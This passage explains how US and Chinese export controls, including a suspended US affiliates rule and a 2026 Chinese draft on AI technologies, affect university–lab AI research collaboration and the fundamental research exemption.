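Another American rule would extend existing restrictions on listed foreign organisations to their affiliates. The government has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A university that works with a Chinese laboratory may therefore have to recheck its partner's ownership in January 2027.

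In October 2026 China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. American law has a similar exemption for fundamental research, and COGR (2024), an association of American research institutions, urged the government to preserve it.

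These exemptions allow American and Chinese teams to run the same experiment on open-weight models, each on its own computers, and publish the results. They help much less with company secrets, because the American exemption generally applies only if the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. If a company shares its private training methods on condition that the results stay confidential, the project loses the exemption, and the partners may need a licence before discussing the work with Chinese colleagues.
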